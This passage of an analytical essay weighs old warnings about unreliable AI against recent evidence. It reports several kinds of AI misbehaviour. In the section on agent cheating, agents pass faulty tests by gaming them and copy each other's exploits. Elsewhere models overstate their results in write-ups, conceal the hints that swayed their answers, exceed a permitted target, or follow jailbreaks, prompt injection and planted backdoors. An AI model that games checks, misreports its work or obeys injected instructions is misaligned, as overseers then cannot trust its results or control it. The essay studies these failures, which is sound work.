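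The answer also depends on when the model uses the checker. If Lean only verifies a finished proof, it adds certainty but none of the ideas. If the model submits a draft, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps thousands of times, Lean becomes part of the search. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to the second case, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem and the task was to write a complete proof that Lean would accept. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 11 days under one researcher. The Lean version of the VP ≠ VNP proof doesn't show how much the checker helped to find the proof.

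The combination of model and checker can reasonably be called a hybrid, but the inventive part of the reasoning comes from the learned network. The combination supports Launchbury's advice to bring the first two waves together, at least where people need certainty, but the network's contribution counts against his belief that second-wave systems could do little reasoning themselves.

Marcus has cited similar combinations as support for his own view. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that leading language models had improved partly by using symbolic tools, such as code interpreters. He has a point, because a model that writes a program to do its arithmetic avoids the sort of failure that GPT-3 showed. Besides making networks bigger, developers now also train them further by trial and reward.

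The best reply is that these tools fall far short of what Marcus said would be necessary. A code interpreter supplies operations over variables, but not built-in knowledge of space, time and causality, or a cognitive model of the situation. The language model has to interpret the problem, recognize that a program would help and write it. That ability comes mostly from training, as Sutton would have expected. His lesson also allows for search, so a model that tries many proofs and checks each one is hardly a counterexample to it.

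### Problems without a checker

Marcus's distinction between closed and open domains holds up better against the mathematical results than his case for built-in symbols does. Mathematics is vast, but a formal proof is either valid or not, and Lean can check it with little computation. Mathematics resembles Go in this respect. Success in such domains does not guarantee success at problems where feedback is slow, hard to obtain or ambiguous.

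Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on a problem of this harder kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

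These scores are poor, but the target was a method that had already worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short of it too. The test also can't show why the models fell short. They may have lacked symbolic machinery, or they may have chosen their experiments poorly, which further training might improve. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

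## Whether the warnings about unreliable AI still hold

Each of Launchbury's warnings about second-wave systems needs to be tested separately. AI's mathematical results don't show whether the warnings were right, because a system can prove theorems and still make strange mistakes on other tasks.

### The boy with the baseball bat

To illustrate a bizarre mistake, Launchbury used a photograph that a second-wave system had captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat". According to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*, the picture showed a baby with a toothbrush. Prabhakar's slides, which credit the example to the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li, pair it with a much better caption about a construction worker in an orange safety vest. A captioning network learns which words tend to go with which visual patterns. In its training photographs, children gripping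 long thin objects were probably holding bats more often than toothbrushes.

Language models make a similar mistake with facts when they produce fluent but unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) links hallucination to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain, and notes that models hallucinate most about subjects that were rare in their training data.

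Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2025 the lowest rate was 28% and the next lowest 48%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test. By autumn 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 4% and 11%. The comparison is rough because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, but the fall is so large that most of it is probably real.

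Carbon also had the best net score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, its two scores imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 4–5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. About one in 14 of its definite answers was therefore wrong. Argon's 4% is less impressive than it looks because its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

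AI models find it harder to stay accurate in longer conversations. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, and had another model ask follow-up questions. They told the models to cite sources, and for every subject except code an automated judge looked up and read those sources. The best performer, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, or 60% without search. The test includes obscure material by design, and newer models have since appeared, so 30% is not a typical rate for everyday use now. But models commonly cite a real and relevant source and then add details that it does not contain, an error that is hard for a reader to catch.

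Professionals still miss errors like these. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that hallucinations appeared in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

Reliability also varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, complete research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does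 not measure ability alone.

These figures don't quite support Launchbury's warning, because failing at difficult engineering isn't bizarre, but they show that success at one job is a poor guide to success at the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. Most people would find the mathematics much harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

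Small error rates become serious in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step has a 99% chance of success, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% per step raises the chance of completing the task to about 90%.

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than this calculation suggests. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake uncorrected. Its chance of success rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts are no better. But mistakes are not always independent. Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations later in conversations, because models built on their own earlier errors.

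Repairing a mistake also requires something that reveals it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts, some involving software packages that don't exist. Nearly half of the resulting hallucinations would cause an error when someone tried to install, import or compile the code, so an agent could notice them. But for 43% of them, the code would compile and run, and the only sign of the mistake would be a false claim that someone would have to spot.

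### The panda and the gibbon

In Launchbury's next example, an engineer used a vision network's calculations to design a faint pattern and added it to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but the network now labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% certainty. Changes too slight to see can add up across thousands of pixels and change the category the network chooses. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such patterns, so a network can do very well in normal testing and still have this weakness.

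Average accuracy is a poor measure of security. A system that fails on one input in a thousand may be good enough for everyday use, but an attacker can search for one of those inputs and use it repeatedly.

Attackers can manipulate language models with ordinary words. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Instructions and information both reach the model as text, and it can confuse the two.

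Developers still treat prompt injection and jailbreaks as current problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers tests for both, including jailbreaks spread over several messages. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of the risk from a single jailbreak. Launchbury's warning therefore still applies, and it matters more now that models can act on what they read. A manipulated agent with access to someone's email could send messages, whereas the panda network could only mislabel an image.

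### What Tay learned

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it down 24 hours later, after users had deliberately sent it offensive messages and it had started to produce its own. In his Technica Curiosa article, Launchbury wrote that Tay was "very successful at reflecting what it was receiving". He concluded that developers must be very careful about what data a continuously learning system receives.

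Most current chatbots don't have this exact weakness, because conversations don't change the trained network. Voss and Jovanović considered that a defect, but it also prevents a crowd of strangers from retraining a model in a day. Developers who use conversations to train a later version can at least filter them first.

Corrupted training data is a different problem, because the damage happens before release. Language models learn from far more text than people could check by hand, and someone may have planted harmful examples in it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In one version, they did so only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor, and it is harder to find than Tay's fault, which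 anyone on Twitter could see.

### The cat's ears and paws

Launchbury complained that a second-wave system could offer only a probability as its reason for labelling a picture a cat. He wanted it to point to the ears, paws and fur. DARPA's explainable AI programme set out to build systems that could do this. Prabhakar's slides add the more demanding aim that a user should know when the system would succeed or fail. According to C4ISRNET, the programme also employed psychologists to find out what people need to know before they can work comfortably with a machine.

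Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The reviewers found no single method that suited every user. The programme produced useful techniques and evidence about how people use explanations, but no general way to explain a neural network's decisions.

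Language models that accept images can now readily give the explanation Launchbury wanted, including the ears and paws. But a plausible reason is not necessarily the one that produced the answer. The caption system could presumably have learned to justify its caption by adding that the object was long and wooden.

Researchers test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether it mentions the hint among its reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, so researchers can check both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the gap was wider for one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with 93% for the reasoning and 0% for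 the answers.

The longer reasoning texts are more informative, but they are not a full record either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which models disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that when other researchers cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, the answer often stayed the same. The paper takes this as evidence that the answer did not depend on those steps.

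That inference is stronger for simple questions than for difficult ones. A model may name a country's capital without written steps, but it could hardly produce a long proof without them. The measurements are also uncertain. In *Lie to Me*, two ways of judging whether models had disclosed the hints gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but a bank that wants to know whether its model rejected an applicant because of her postcode needs the actual cause, not a plausible explanation about her income. Launchbury's complaint that these systems offer only a probability is out of date, but his underlying concern that people can't find out why a system made a decision is still largely justified.

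### Human error and falling error rates

One reply to these warnings is that people are unreliable too. They misread pictures, fall for fraud, pick up bad habits and misstate the reasons for their decisions. Prabhakar accepted part of this. According to C4ISRNET, she said the best systems were statistically better than people at identifying images but went wrong "in ways that no human would ever be wrong".

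Models tend to make the same errors as one another, which matters more than how strange the errors are. Strangeness is not a serious drawback if the errors are rare enough. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 33 of the 270 prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and 11 fooled all of them. If each model had a 50% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, all 17 would be wrong about once in 131,000 prompts. People often guard against mistakes by asking for a second opinion, but this works much less well when the second adviser tends to make the same mistakes.

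People also use signs of doubt in a model's answer to decide what to check, but about two thirds of the hallucinations in that study showed none. Stronger models hedged more often. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says that existing institutions assume oversight at a human pace is enough, which may not be true for agents that work much faster.

The other reply is that error rates have fallen, which is true, and not only for factual questions. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The baseball bat example is now a badly outdated basis for judging AI.

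But as systems improve, people give them longer tasks. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and doesn't correct them has about a 10% chance of failing a ten-step task. If the error rate falls to 0.1% but the task grows to 100 steps, the chance is still about 10%. Lower error rates make AI more useful, but whether they make a given piece of work safer depends on how much people delegate and how serious a mistake would be.

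### Cheating that spreads between agents

Launchbury's warnings concern a single system and the data people give it. Developers now also run agents in teams that share files and messages, and one agent's bad behaviour can influence the rest. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three recent cases that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group.

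Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test one way this can happen. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing grade. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that just returned the wrong answer the test expected.

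Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record that marked it as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Agents may have taken the acceptance as permission, or they may have copied the only kind of code that passed. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the cheat the same and changing what the record said about it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore made a difference, but so many agents still cheated that the example must have mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well.

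Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Such reasoning can leave out the real causes, so Vaid gave more weight to the experiments that changed the label. Those experiments are a good example of how to investigate a system's reasons without relying on its own account of them.

The cheating spread more slowly when nothing in the record marked it as accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where agents given a second problem cheated 70% of the time if the first had come with an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

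The spread resembles what happened to Tay, except that the bad examples came from other agents and the networks were not retrained. The agents picked up the behaviour from text they read while working, so preventing users from retraining a model does not protect against it.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Import AI (2026) describes a similar case without a planted cheat, a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved.

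Some models are more prone to cheating than others. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. But in Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training may explain this, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

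Honest agents were much more able to stop the cheating if they warned the team chat before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.
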